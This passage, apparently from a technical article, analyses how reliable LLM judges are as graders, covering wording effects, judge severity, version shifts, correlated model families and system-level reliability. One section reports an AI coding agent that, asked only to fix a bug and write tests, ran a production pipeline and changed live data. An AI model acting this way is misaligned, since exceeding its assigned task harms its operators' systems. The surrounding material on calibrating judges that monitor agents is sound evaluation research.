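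The score also misses the common shift, which is the part of the wording effect that averaging over cases can't remove. If a reworded prompt raises every grade by exactly one point and no grade is cut off at the top of the scale, the same responses are still grouped together, so the variation within each group is unchanged and the score is zero. The fitted thresholds $\beta_{pk}$ would reveal the shift, so a lab using this method should check them too.

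Even with these trivial edits, all seven judge models exceeded the limit on at least one criterion. On summaries, the most stable task, 11 of the 28 combinations of model and criterion stayed within the limit. GPT-4o scored 0.05 or 0.06 on three of the four criteria but 0.29 on coherence. Scores for text were mostly below 0.30, while scores for generated images ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, so no model stayed within the limit on any image criterion.

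More detailed instructions usually made grading more consistent. On one dialogue criterion, naturalness, they lowered GPT-4o's inconsistency score from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking it to reason first lowered the score to 0.01. The researchers recommend both steps, but asking for reasoning made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria, and on one of them its score rose from 0.21 to 0.47. A lab therefore can't assume that reasoning will make its own judge model more consistent.

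### Perfect repeats, different phrasings

Zhu (2026) explains in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* why a lab can't assess this problem with statistics from a single prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard measure of internal consistency was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the known correct verdicts. The low coefficient was therefore not evidence of poor marking, since a marker who made no errors would have got about the same result. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.7%, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

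The same applies to a formula that estimates how often pass/fail decisions are correct. For a pass mark of five points, it estimated 0.81 for the judge model and 0.78 for the error-free verdicts. The judge model's actual accuracy was 0.93. Both statistics treat the checklist items as varying and the judge model and its prompt as fixed.

Zhu raises a related objection to the item response study, which also reports a reliability coefficient and takes any value under 0.7 to mean that the model is fundamentally unsuited to judging. That coefficient falls when the responses are similar in quality, regardless of how the judge model behaves, just as percent GRR gets worse when the cases are alike. The objection doesn't apply to the 0.1 limit, which is calculated separately.

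As a remedy, Zhu proposes having the judge model grade the same responses under several phrasings of the instruction. Zhu tested this in a simulation with 210 responses, three phrasings, and a judge model that always gives the same grade to the same request. Repeating one prompt would give such a model a perfect reliability of 1.000. With three phrasings, the estimated phrasing variance averaged 0.177, close to the 0.175 that Zhu had put into the simulation, and the reliability was 0.865, equivalent to a percent GRR of about 37.

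Zhu chose the phrasing variance, so the simulation doesn't show how large it is in real judge models. It does show that a judge can be perfectly repeatable and still depend on wording, and that a lab can detect this dependence. But the estimates are imprecise because three phrasings give only two degrees of freedom, the same problem as with three judge models. Across individual simulated studies, the variance estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, which is larger than the phrasing variance itself, and the middle 90% of reliability estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.99.

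### Does wording matter much?

Researchers disagree about how much wording matters. In the safety data, wording accounted for about 4% of the variance, and Messing concludes from this that prompt engineering isn't the bottleneck. But Messing also cites work in which formatting choices alone changed accuracy by 76 percentage points, and other work in which edits that kept the meaning accounted for up to half of the variance in performance.

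Much of the conflict arises because people count different things as wording. Changing the template or omitting a format instruction can stop a model from giving a readable answer, so Messing distinguishes the 76-point result from paraphrasing. Vague prompts can also have large effects. One study Messing cites found more variance when the prompt didn't fully specify the task, which fits the improvement from detailed instructions in the item response study. When a rubric is vague, the judge model has to fill in the definition, and small changes in phrasing can lead it to different ones.

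The measured effect of wording also depends on the cases. About 94% of the verdicts in Messing's safety data were "safe", and the verdicts on most cases were unanimous, so a paraphrase had little chance to change the result. Feng and colleagues used benchmarks designed to test judge models, and more of those verdicts would be close enough for a paraphrase to change. Messing's five wordings may also have been unusually alike because one language model wrote them. Messing therefore treats the estimated effect of wording as a lower bound.

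Finally, wording's share of the variance, like percent GRR, depends on the other sources of variance in the study. If three judge models disagree sharply, wording will have a small share even if it moves the grades as much as it does in other studies. The common shift, in points on the grading scale or in percentage points for a failure rate, is more informative. A shift of two percentage points would be negligible for a system that fails 30% of the time, but larger than the entire allowed failure rate for one that is supposed to fail less than 1% of the time.

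## Changing the judge model

Replacing the judge model can change grades far more than rewording its instructions. In Messing's safety data, disagreement between judge models about particular cases accounted for more than ten times as much variance as wording did.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) contains examples of two different kinds of disagreement. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, had 16 judge models score sessions of AI coding agents from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic harm). In one session, an agent that was only supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline and changed live data. In another, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file, though tokens of that type are public by design. Three of the judge models gave these scores:

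| Judge model | Production pipeline | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |

GPT-5.5 scored both sessions 5 points higher than Sonnet, so subtracting 5 from GPT-5.5's scores would make the two agree. No single offset would make GPT-5.5 agree with Gemini, because they differ by 1 point on one session and 6 on the other.

### Strictness and disagreement about cases

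A constant gap between two judge models is a difference in severity, the testing term for a rater's general strictness, and the variance model represents it as the judge effect $J$. A lab can estimate this gap by having both models grade the same cases, and then subtract it. A gap that changes from case to case is the interaction $CJ$. Subtracting an offset can't remove the interaction, but averaging over several judge models reduces it.

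Even pure severity may not be a constant number of points. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten survey questions about the hatefulness of social media comments. Their model gives the log-odds that a judge chooses one response over the next milder one as

$$\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the hatefulness of comment $n$, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of question $i$, $\alpha_j$ the reluctance of judge $j$ to give the more hateful response, and $\tau_k$ the threshold for response $k$. If a new judge is one unit more reluctant than the old one, a 50% chance of the more hateful response falls to 27%, but a 95% chance falls only to 87%. A fixed offset in points or percentages can therefore be wrong near the ends of the scale, even if the judges differ only in reluctance.

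Sachdeva and Boudol then add terms for each judge's departures on particular questions and on comments about particular groups. The models differed from human raters in these departures as well as in severity.

### The AILuminate safety benchmark

Messing's safety cases come from AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Messing took 36 of its prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories, and collected answers from four AI systems, which gave 141 cases after excluding three refusals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged each case safe or unsafe under five wordings and three temperatures, with eight repeats.

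| Source | Share of the variance of one verdict |
|---|---|
| Case-by-judge interaction | 44.2% |
| Repeats and higher-order interactions | 28.5% |
| Cases within a hazard category | 17.9% |
| Hazard categories | 4.2% |
| Case-by-wording interaction | 4.0% |
| Everything else | 1.2% |

The table leaves out the general effects of judge model and temperature, which Messing treats as fixed. Including them lowers the interaction's share only to 43.9%, so they account for less than 1% of the variance. Only the two rows for cases and categories, 22.1% in total, reflect real differences between responses. The other 77.9% gives a percent GRR of 100 × √0.779 ≈ 88, far above the car industry's limit of 30.

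Pass/fail verdicts can make strictness look like disagreement about cases. Suppose two judge models agree on all but 6% of cases, which only the stricter one fails. The variance formulas give 0.0018 for strictness and 0.028 for the interaction, because the extra strictness changes only a few verdicts. A log-odds model would attribute most of this pattern to strictness. But when Messing fitted such a model to the safety data, the interaction's share rose to 87%. The three judge models therefore do seem to disagree about which cases are unsafe, although the interaction's share depends on the scale.

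When Messing left out each judge model in turn, the interaction still made up 33% to 45% of the variance, so one odd judge does not explain the result. A difference in ability between the models doesn't seem to explain it either. On 24 of the cases, the interaction's share was 23.8% for the original three judges, 28.3% for three open-weight models and 60.6% for three of the strongest commercial models. With so few cases, most of them uncontroversial, a handful of disputed answers could account for much of the difference between these panels. The result is still evidence against the idea that stronger judge models will automatically agree.

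The shares in the table apply to a single verdict and would be very different for an average. Messing projects that doubling the number of cases would cut the variance of the average safety rate by 38.7%. Doubling halves every term that shrinks with more cases, so those terms must make up about 77% of the variance. The other 23% comes from effects such as a wording that makes one judge model stricter on everything. In a single verdict, these effects are part of the last row, which accounts for only 1.2% of the variance. A large share of an average's variance therefore can't be converted into a percent GRR.

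The average safety rate was 94.2%, with a 95% interval of ±2.8 percentage points. Using one judge model instead of three would increase the variance by 106% and widen the interval to about ±4.0 points.

### Two chatbot benchmarks by factory standards

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu et al.) reports variance components for single scores, so percent GRR can be calculated directly from them. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions, and the same five scored every answer from 1 to 10.

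Percent GRR depends on which variance components we count as signal. Here the signal is the variance between cases. Each case is one response, so this variance includes differences between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. The error consists of the judge offsets and the residual, which combines case-by-judge disagreement with repeat noise. The last column shows what would remain if the lab corrected every judge's offset perfectly.

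| System graded | Responses | Judge offsets | Residual | Percent GRR | Without offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.80 | 0.95 | 1.49 | 76 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.12 | 0.50 | 1.13 | 77 | 71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 75 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 85 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 87 | 82 |

All five are far above 30, with or without the offsets. Under Wheeler's more lenient classification, the grader is a Third Class gauge for every system. Because the judges ran at temperature zero, much of the residual is probably their disagreement about cases.

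The researchers also used MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental health support sessions scored from 1 to 5. Percent GRR was between 91 and 98, or between 74 and 95 without the offsets. These figures are high partly because each system's sessions were very similar in quality. For Claude, the variance between sessions was only 0.007. Four of the five judges still ranked the five systems in the same order, so a grader can distinguish between systems even when it is nearly useless for telling one system's responses apart.

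The offsets matter much more in an average than in a single score. For Qwen on MT-Bench, they account for 22% of the variance of one score but 96% of the variance of an average over 80 questions graded by a single judge.

Correcting the offsets is harder than it looks from the last column, because an offset measured in one setting may not apply in another. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 scored Qwen's answers 1.04 points below the panel average but Claude's only 0.71 below. Judges also favoured their own answers. On MindEval, Claude scored its own answers 0.41 points above the panel average and every other system's answers below the average. If a lab measured Claude's strictness on other systems' answers and applied that correction to Claude's scores for its own, those scores would move even further above the panel average.

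### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested language models the way exam boards test human markers, and set most of the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Twelve judge models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The repeats let this study separate the three kinds of error.

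| Source | Variance | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, including their topics | 14,552 | 121 |
| Judge severity | 4,048 | 64 |
| Judge-by-essay and judge-by-topic | 3,716 | 61 |
| Repeats | 1,877 | 43 |

Percent GRR is 63 here, and severity and case-specific disagreement are almost equally large. Removing severity would lower percent GRR to 53, and unlimited repeats would lower it further to 45. The remaining error is disagreement about particular essays and topics.

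The most lenient judge model, Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below. Their correlations with the human marks were 0.50 and 0.53, so a lab that chose its judge by correlation would not notice the 219-point gap. On a second set of essays, in English, two trained human markers differed in average severity by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most lenient and strictest judge models was 15% to 33% of the scale. A range over eleven judges will be wider than a gap between two people, but the standard deviation of the models' severity was also 8 to 15 times the value implied by the human pair.

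Sunkavalli later tested how well an offset corrects the marks. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human marks but failed on the marks from Amazon's Nova Lite. An offset estimated from 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the pass mark. Some of these errors may be in the human marks, which came from public correction websites and had no second marker.

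A single offset may not be enough, partly because some judges use a narrower range of marks than people do, and so overrate weak essays and underrate strong ones. The Brazilian data seem to show a very large effect, but noise in the human marks would create a similar pattern, because an essay that a person marked too low by chance will look overrated by any other marker. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one human's marks and compared the judges' marks with the other human's. The narrowing remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on the last, so a lab has to check for it on its own rubric.

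The audit also looked for halo effects, in which a marker's overall impression influences scores that should be separate, such as those for grammar and argument. The planned comparison suggested that judge models had more halo than trained people, but it used different essays and rubrics for the two groups. When Sunkavalli repeated it with the same essays and rubric, no judge model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human markers. Whether judge models have more halo than people remains an open question, but any halo means that five scores from one call aren't five independent measurements. In a test with six cheaper judge models, scoring each criterion in a separate call cut the median halo measure from 0.31 to 0.16.

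### A new version is a new judge

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer models from the same provider. All five changes in severity were larger than chance would explain.

| Change of judge model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

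A school that upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would see its students' marks drop by 133 points with no change in their writing. A lab that upgraded the judge model in its safety grader could similarly mistake the shift in scores for an improvement or decline in the system it tests. The size and direction of the shift could not be predicted from the provider, since Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next.

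The size of the change also varied from essay to essay. From one version to the next, the change in score had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points across essays, depending on the pair of versions. With three calls per version, repeat noise of average size would produce a standard deviation of only about 35 points. An offset can therefore restore the average grade after an update while individual essays still get different grades than before.

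The safest approach is to treat each version as a different judge model and repeat at least part of the gauge study. Twenty essays marked by both versions were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. With 100 human-marked essays per version, the lab could remove the 133-point shift with an error of about 13 points either way.

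Comparing an old judge with its replacement requires access to both, and a provider can withdraw either. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study. A lab should therefore save the old judge's grades on a fixed set of cases while the model is still available. All the models in the audit ran on one commercial platform, so changes to the platform's software may have contributed to the shifts. A lab that uses the same platform will see its grades change whether the model or the software is responsible.

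### A random sample or a fixed choice

The width of an error bar depends on whether the lab treats the judge model as one of many it could have used. On MT-Bench, the Llama judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 8.39 ± 0.16, and the Claude judge gave them 5.99 ± 0.23. Each interval covers the uncertainty for that judge alone. If the lab treats the judge as a random draw from the panel, the calculation should also include the variance between judges, which is 0.95, and the interval grows to about ±1.9 points.

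One reason to treat the judge as fixed is that labs don't draw their judge models at random from a known population. Another is that the strictness of other judges is mostly irrelevant to some questions, such as whether a lab's chatbot has improved since last month when the same judge graded it both times. An average over judges may also have no useful meaning. In Messing's test with pairs of political texts, Claude Haiku chose the first text 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34% and Gemini 55% to 71%. The overall average of 34% describes none of the three well. The right response is to find out why the judges differ, because a wider error bar doesn't explain the difference.

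One argument for treating the judge as random is that labs often state results without naming a judge model. If a lab reports that "this chatbot's answers average 2.1 for harmfulness", readers will assume that another competent lab would get a similar result. If another lab could easily have got 3.0 with an equally reasonable judge, an interval of ±0.1 is misleading. Providers also replace models often, so the lab may not be able to keep using the same judge.

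Zhu and colleagues define the target as the average of their five-judge panel. With $K$ judges drawn from a panel of $K_{tot}$, the judge part of the variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_J}{K} \times \frac{K_{tot}-K}{K_{tot}-1}$$

Judge variance adds no uncertainty when the five judges are the whole population of interest and all five grade everything. If they are instead a sample from a larger population, judge variance alone still contributes at least ±0.95 points for Qwen.

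Messing treats each judge model's general strictness as a fixed effect and reports it separately, but treats the judge's interactions with cases and wordings as random, which widens the error bar. In the safety data, 95% intervals based only on the scatter between cases contained the average over all judges, wordings and temperatures 80% of the time, while Messing's wider intervals contained it 93% of the time. The wider intervals worked because the three judges had similar overall safety rates. In the test with pairs of political texts, where the judges' overall rates differed, even the wider intervals contained the average only 31% of the time.

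It seems best to base the treatment of variance between judges on what the lab claims. If the lab reports a property of the chatbot without limiting the claim to a named judge model and version, it should include that variance, or at least give each judge's result separately.

### Judges from one family

Treating judges as random also requires them to be independent, and models from the same developer often aren't. Apollo Research compared each judge's scores on 2,904 coding sessions with reference scores and measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. A judge's constant strictness doesn't affect a correlation, so these correlations reflect errors that an offset can't fix.

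For example, the public token from the start of this section had a reference score of 2. The Claude and Gemini models that Apollo lists gave it between 1 and 3, while GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano gave it 5, 7 and 8. A lab with a panel of these three GPT models would have seen them all score it 5 or higher and might have taken that as confirmation.

If $m$ judges have equally large errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair, the error variance of their average is

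$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}$$

Three judges with a correlation of 0.78 reduce the variance by only 15%, whereas three independent judges would reduce it by 67%. The three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges, and even an unlimited number at the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1.3.

The actual correlation may be somewhat lower, because other language models produced the reference scores, and any mistake in a reference score adds the same error to every judge. But that would raise the correlations for all pairs of judges, so it doesn't explain why the Claude and GPT families stand out from Gemini.

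A gauge study that uses judges from only one model family will make the grader look too good, because it counts the family's shared errors as real differences between cases. In the worked example, the case-by-judge variance was 0.10. If the three judges shared 78% of it, the study would find only 0.022, and percent GRR would fall from 42 to 37 with no improvement in the grades. Several versions of Claude and one GPT model are closer to two operators than to four or five. Versions within a family can still differ greatly in strictness. Two versions of Sonnet were 133 points apart.

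In Apollo's tests, the most accurate panels of two or three judges all combined models from different developers, and averaging scores from different models almost always beat calling one model repeatedly. The best single judge had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, and the best panel of three reached 0.92. Apollo chose these panels and measured their accuracy on the same sessions, so the gain on new cases would probably be smaller.

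## What counts as the part: single responses or whole systems

A lab may use its grader to compare the harmfulness of single responses or of whole chatbots, and each use needs a different gauge study. In the first, the part is a single response, as in the worked example, and the grader has to detect differences between responses. In the second, the part is a whole system, and differences between its responses become a source of sampling error because the system's average depends on which questions the lab asked.

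In generalizability theory, the object of measurement is whatever a study sets out to measure. Brennan (1992) explains in *Generalizability Theory* that in school evaluations this is often the class, and differences among pupils then contribute to the error.

The same ratings can measure one kind of object reliably and another poorly. Spring, Pittman and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability of High Frequency Oscillation Evaluations in the Ripple Band*, had six specialists rate thousands of quarter-second brain recordings from epilepsy patients for a fast rhythm that may help surgeons find the source of seizures. The panel's average rating had a reliability of only 0.588 for whether a particular recording contained the rhythm, but the ratings had a reliability of 0.983 for which specialists were stricter. Each recording had at most six ratings, whereas each specialist had rated thousands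 of recordings.

### A model with the system as the part

Atul Anand's *Ask Which, Not How Good* applies this idea to LLM graders. Several systems answer the same questions, and every judge model grades every answer several times. A case is now a combination of a system $s$ and a question $q$, so the model needs more terms:

$$y_{sqjk} = \mu + S_s + Q_q + J_j + (SQ)_{sq} + (SJ)_{sj} + (QJ)_{qj} + (SQJ)_{sqj} + E_{sqjk}$$

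$S_s$ is how far system $s$ lies above or below the average system, and $Q_q$ is how high all systems score on question $q$. $(SQ)_{sq}$ is system $s$'s particular strength or weakness on question $q$. $(SJ)_{sj}$ is judge $j$'s bias toward system $s$'s answers, beyond the judge's general leniency.

In a study of single responses, the first two effects and their interaction are signal, because together they make up the differences between cases. In a study of systems, only $S$ is signal. The effects $Q$, $J$ and $(QJ)$ are the same for every system, so they cancel when the lab compares systems on the same questions with the same judges, but not when it compares a system's score with a fixed standard.

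With $n$ questions, $m$ judge models and $r$ repeats, the error variance of a system's average in such a comparison is

$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{SQ}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{SJ}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{SQJ}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_E}{nmr}$$

and the reliability is $\sigma^2_S / (\sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_\delta)$.

### The single-judge ceiling

Suppose the lab uses one judge model and keeps adding questions. Three of the four error terms shrink toward zero, but $\sigma^2_{SJ}$ stays the same because it isn't divided by $n$. The reliability therefore approaches a ceiling:

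$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_S}{\sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_{SJ}}$$

For example, the GPT-5.2 judge in *CyclicJudge* was 0.33 points harsher on Qwen's answers than on Claude's, relative to the panel. Adding more questions would make the estimate of this disadvantage more precise but would not reduce the disadvantage itself.

An older formula from test theory can overstate the benefit of a longer test because it divides all the error by the test's length. In Brennan's example, three essay topics and two raters give a reliability of 0.74. The formula predicts 0.85 with twice as many topics, but the correct figure is 0.82, since extra topics don't reduce disagreement between raters about particular students.

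Anand also defines the minimum detectable difference between two systems:

$$MDD = 1.96\sqrt{2\sigma^2_\delta}$$

The 2 is there because both averages contain error. If two systems are equally good, the observed difference between them will exceed this amount only 5% of the time. The detectable difference is more dependable than the reliability because it doesn't use $\sigma^2_S$, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen systems. In Anand's data, the interval around the detectable difference was about ±7% of the estimate, while the one around $\sigma^2_S$ was more than 100%.

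On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the variance was 0.044 between systems, 0.286 for the system-by-question interaction and 0.267 for the three-way interaction. Anand's other results imply about 0.029 for the system-by-judge interaction and 0.12 for repeats. With one judge and one call per answer, these components give:

| Questions | Error variance | Reliability | Detectable difference, 0–5 scale |
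|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.052 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0.038 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 0.029 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

Going from 80 questions to 1,000 would cost more than twelve times as much and lower the detectable difference by only 0.06 points.

Adding cases can make a result more misleading. In Messing's simulations, 95% confidence intervals based only on the scatter between cases contained the true value less often as the number of cases grew, because the intervals narrowed but the error from the choice of judge and wording did not shrink.

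If two systems truly differ by exactly the minimum detectable difference, the observed difference will fall short of it half the time. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a factor of about 2.80 instead of 1.96, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. This would raise MT-Bench's minimum detectable difference from 0.63 points to 0.90. Gaps between closely ranked systems can be too small to meet this standard even without a judge model, as were 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions.

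### Forty-two systems and nine judges

Anand estimated the components from about 350,000 judgments. The 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each, ranging from the GPT-3.5 era to the current frontier. Nine judge models each scored every answer three times, from 0 to 5, under one general rubric. Anand collected these scores after fixing a caching fault that had made the repeats identical. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand built to separate systems.

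Six of the judges were current models from two developers. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of one of the six, accessed through a different provider.

| Question set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, nine | Judges needed, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
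| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |

The last two columns give the number of judges a lab would need for a reliability of 0.80 with 30 questions and three repeats. The ceilings are uncertain. AlpacaEval 2's ceiling of 0.829 has a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.90, so a single current judge may or may not be able to reach 0.80 on it.

MT-Bench requires 25 judges here mainly because only 30 questions were used. With 30 questions, the system-by-question term alone would limit reliability to about 0.82, even with unlimited judges. Having too few judges limits reliability in the same way. With MT-Bench's full 80 questions, the same variance components require about five judges.

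Anand acknowledges that including a deliberately weak judge increases disagreement within the panel and so lowers the ceiling, which is "the direction that flatters this paper's thesis". Anand therefore treats the results from the six current judges as the main ones. These six come from only two developers, and Anand expects a panel from a single developer to do worse. The results are also weak evidence about future judges.

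Disagreement between two copies of the same judge was only 1.4% to 5.0% of the disagreement between different current models, so adding the same model through another provider hardly counts as adding a judge.

The ceiling also depends on the grading protocol. For MT-Bench, Anand replaced the general rubric with the benchmark's own template, its 1–10 scale and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the same systems, questions and eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3. Anand changed these together, so we don't know which helped most.

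System-by-rater variance also limits the reliability of human raters. On SummEval, it was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance between systems for LLM judges, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers. But consistency is easier to improve than correctness. Going from 10 articles and one judge to 50 articles and nine judges raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, while the rank correlation with the experts' consensus rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. These comparisons cover one criterion of one old summarisation task.

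### Improvements in published papers

To check whether these limits matter in practice, Anand converted 60 improvements reported in papers using LLM-graded scales to the 0–5 scale and found a median of 0.28 points. With the nine judges treated as the population, a study using 30 questions and one judge could detect differences of at least 0.58 points on AlpacaEval 2, 0.63 on MT-Bench, 0.71 on Arena-Hard and 1.24 on the screened set.

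Only 17 of the 60 papers used MT-Bench itself, so this comparison is rough. Their median improvement was 0.17 points, and all 17 improvements were below 0.54 points, the smallest difference the benchmark can detect with its 80 questions. The general rubric doesn't explain this result, since the benchmark's own protocol lowered the detectable difference only from 0.61 to 0.56 points in the matched test.

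The choice of judge population matters more. The claim "GPT-4 prefers our system" doesn't cover other judges, so system-by-judge variance is not error for that claim. Without that variance, MT-Bench's remaining variance components give a detectable difference of about 0.25 points at 80 questions. An improvement of 0.17 would still be too small to detect, but some of the larger improvements might be detectable.

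The model may also be too strict for closely related systems. It treats the two systems as independent draws, but a fine-tuned model and its parent probably write in similar ways, so a judge's bias toward one should largely apply to the other and cancel. Anand's test is an extreme case because it compares two sets of answers from the same system. They differed significantly only 2.5% of the time, which suggests that false alarms are rare. However, any bias toward that system affects both sets equally, so the test can't detect the error that causes the ceiling.

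A lab that wants to generalize to other judges can't rely on the usual method of resampling the questions. In Anand's data, that method gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, but the detectable differences were 1.3 to 2.8 times as large.

### Asking which answer is better

Many benchmarks ask the judge to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions. Four judges gave two verdicts on each pair in each order. Incomplete data left 11 systems in the comparison. The variance of the win indicator was 0.0801 between systems and 0.0011 for the system-by-judge interaction, so the single-judge ceiling was 0.0801 / 0.0812 = 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000.

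The systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to much newer models, which makes them easy to separate. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974, depending on the order of the answers. Anand compares these figures with ceilings of 0.600 to 0.798 for scores. That range leaves out the three highest ceilings for the six current judges, which were 0.829, 0.918 and 0.929. The advantage is less certain when compared with those.

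This can be reconciled with Messing's finding that forced choices between political texts were much noisier than ratings, because Messing studied single texts and Anand studied whole systems. A verdict on two nearly equal answers can easily flip between calls, so it is an unreliable measurement of that pair. Over hundreds of questions, such flips average out, but a judge's consistent preference for one system does not. One protocol can therefore be worse than another for single responses but better for systems.

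The noise is still large when there are few questions. With one judge seeing each pair of responses in both orders, the smallest detectable difference was 19.1 percentage points with 30 questions and 9.8 with all 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2. Of 53 improvements that papers had reported as win rates, 37 were too small to detect using all the questions in the benchmarks.

Pairwise comparison also introduces a position effect. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, while the median published improvement in win rate was 7.0 points. The advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a value of 25 for one system, so a lab has to run both orders. Always putting the baseline second would make the advantage cancel when systems are compared only if it were the same for every system.

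### A model or a complete product

A "system" can be a model alone or a model with a particular prompt configuration. Anand's study used the second definition, and on MT-Bench the configurations accounted for 55.7% of the variance between systems. If the question is which model is better, that variance no longer counts as signal, and the nine-judge ceiling falls from 0.600 to 0.404.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger contrast for AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its actions. On nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking complete agents, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the underlying models.

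The scaffold has the same role in their formula as the judge does in Anand's. Some models work better with some scaffolds, and adding tasks doesn't average out this effect. Even with unlimited tasks, the reliability for models would rise by less than 0.10 on each of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the individual figures are very imprecise. A buyer who will use the agent as sold can ignore the low reliabilities for models, because the scaffold is part of the product.

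### How the choice of cases drives the result

The reliability of a system comparison depends on the questions and systems in the study, much as percent GRR depends on the cases.

In Messing's safety data, about 94% of responses were plainly safe, so any difference between the four AI systems depends on a few borderline answers. With about 36 responses per system, changing the verdict on one borderline answer moves a system's safety rate by 2.8 percentage points, which could reverse the order of two similar systems. The easy cases show only that all four systems handle ordinary requests safely.

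Similar systems cause the same problem. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the variance between systems fell to 1.9% to 4.2% of the total on three of the four question sets. On Arena-Hard it was 15.7%, but that estimate is the least certain because it rests on only 17 questions. Neighbours in the true top ten differed by 0.010 to 0.013 points on average, and a single judge would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. The published order of such systems is therefore close to random, though a user loses almost nothing by picking the worse of two neighbours.

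A lab can choose questions that separate systems better. Anand wrote 71 candidates, including questions with false premises, plausible but unsafe requests, and tasks with several interacting constraints. Five systems answered them, a judge from outside the main panel scored the answers, and Anand kept the 38 questions on which the systems differed most. The main study used 30 of these, and the variance between systems was 0.456, ten times that on MT-Bench.

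The screened set also had the largest detectable difference, 1.24 points, partly because the systems' averages covered 2.63 points of the scale, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench. Relative to the spread between systems, the detectable difference was 1.77 standard deviations on the screened set and 2.67 on MT-Bench. Arena-Hard, which Anand did not screen, was better than both at 1.57.

Questions screened with one group of systems may not separate the next. The screened set's share was 16.6% across all the systems but 1.9% in the frontier comparison. Screened questions also no longer represent ordinary use. A safety lab that kept only the requests on which chatbots differ could rank the chatbots more reliably, but the failure rate on those requests would not estimate the failure rate among its users.

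A large variance between systems may also reflect something other than quality. On the public benchmarks, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems. If all the judges prefer longer answers, that shared preference becomes part of the signal in the model.

### A fixed set of cases or the population behind it

The same average can support a claim about accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark or on all questions like them. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the agency's February 2026 publication AI 800-3, calls these "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

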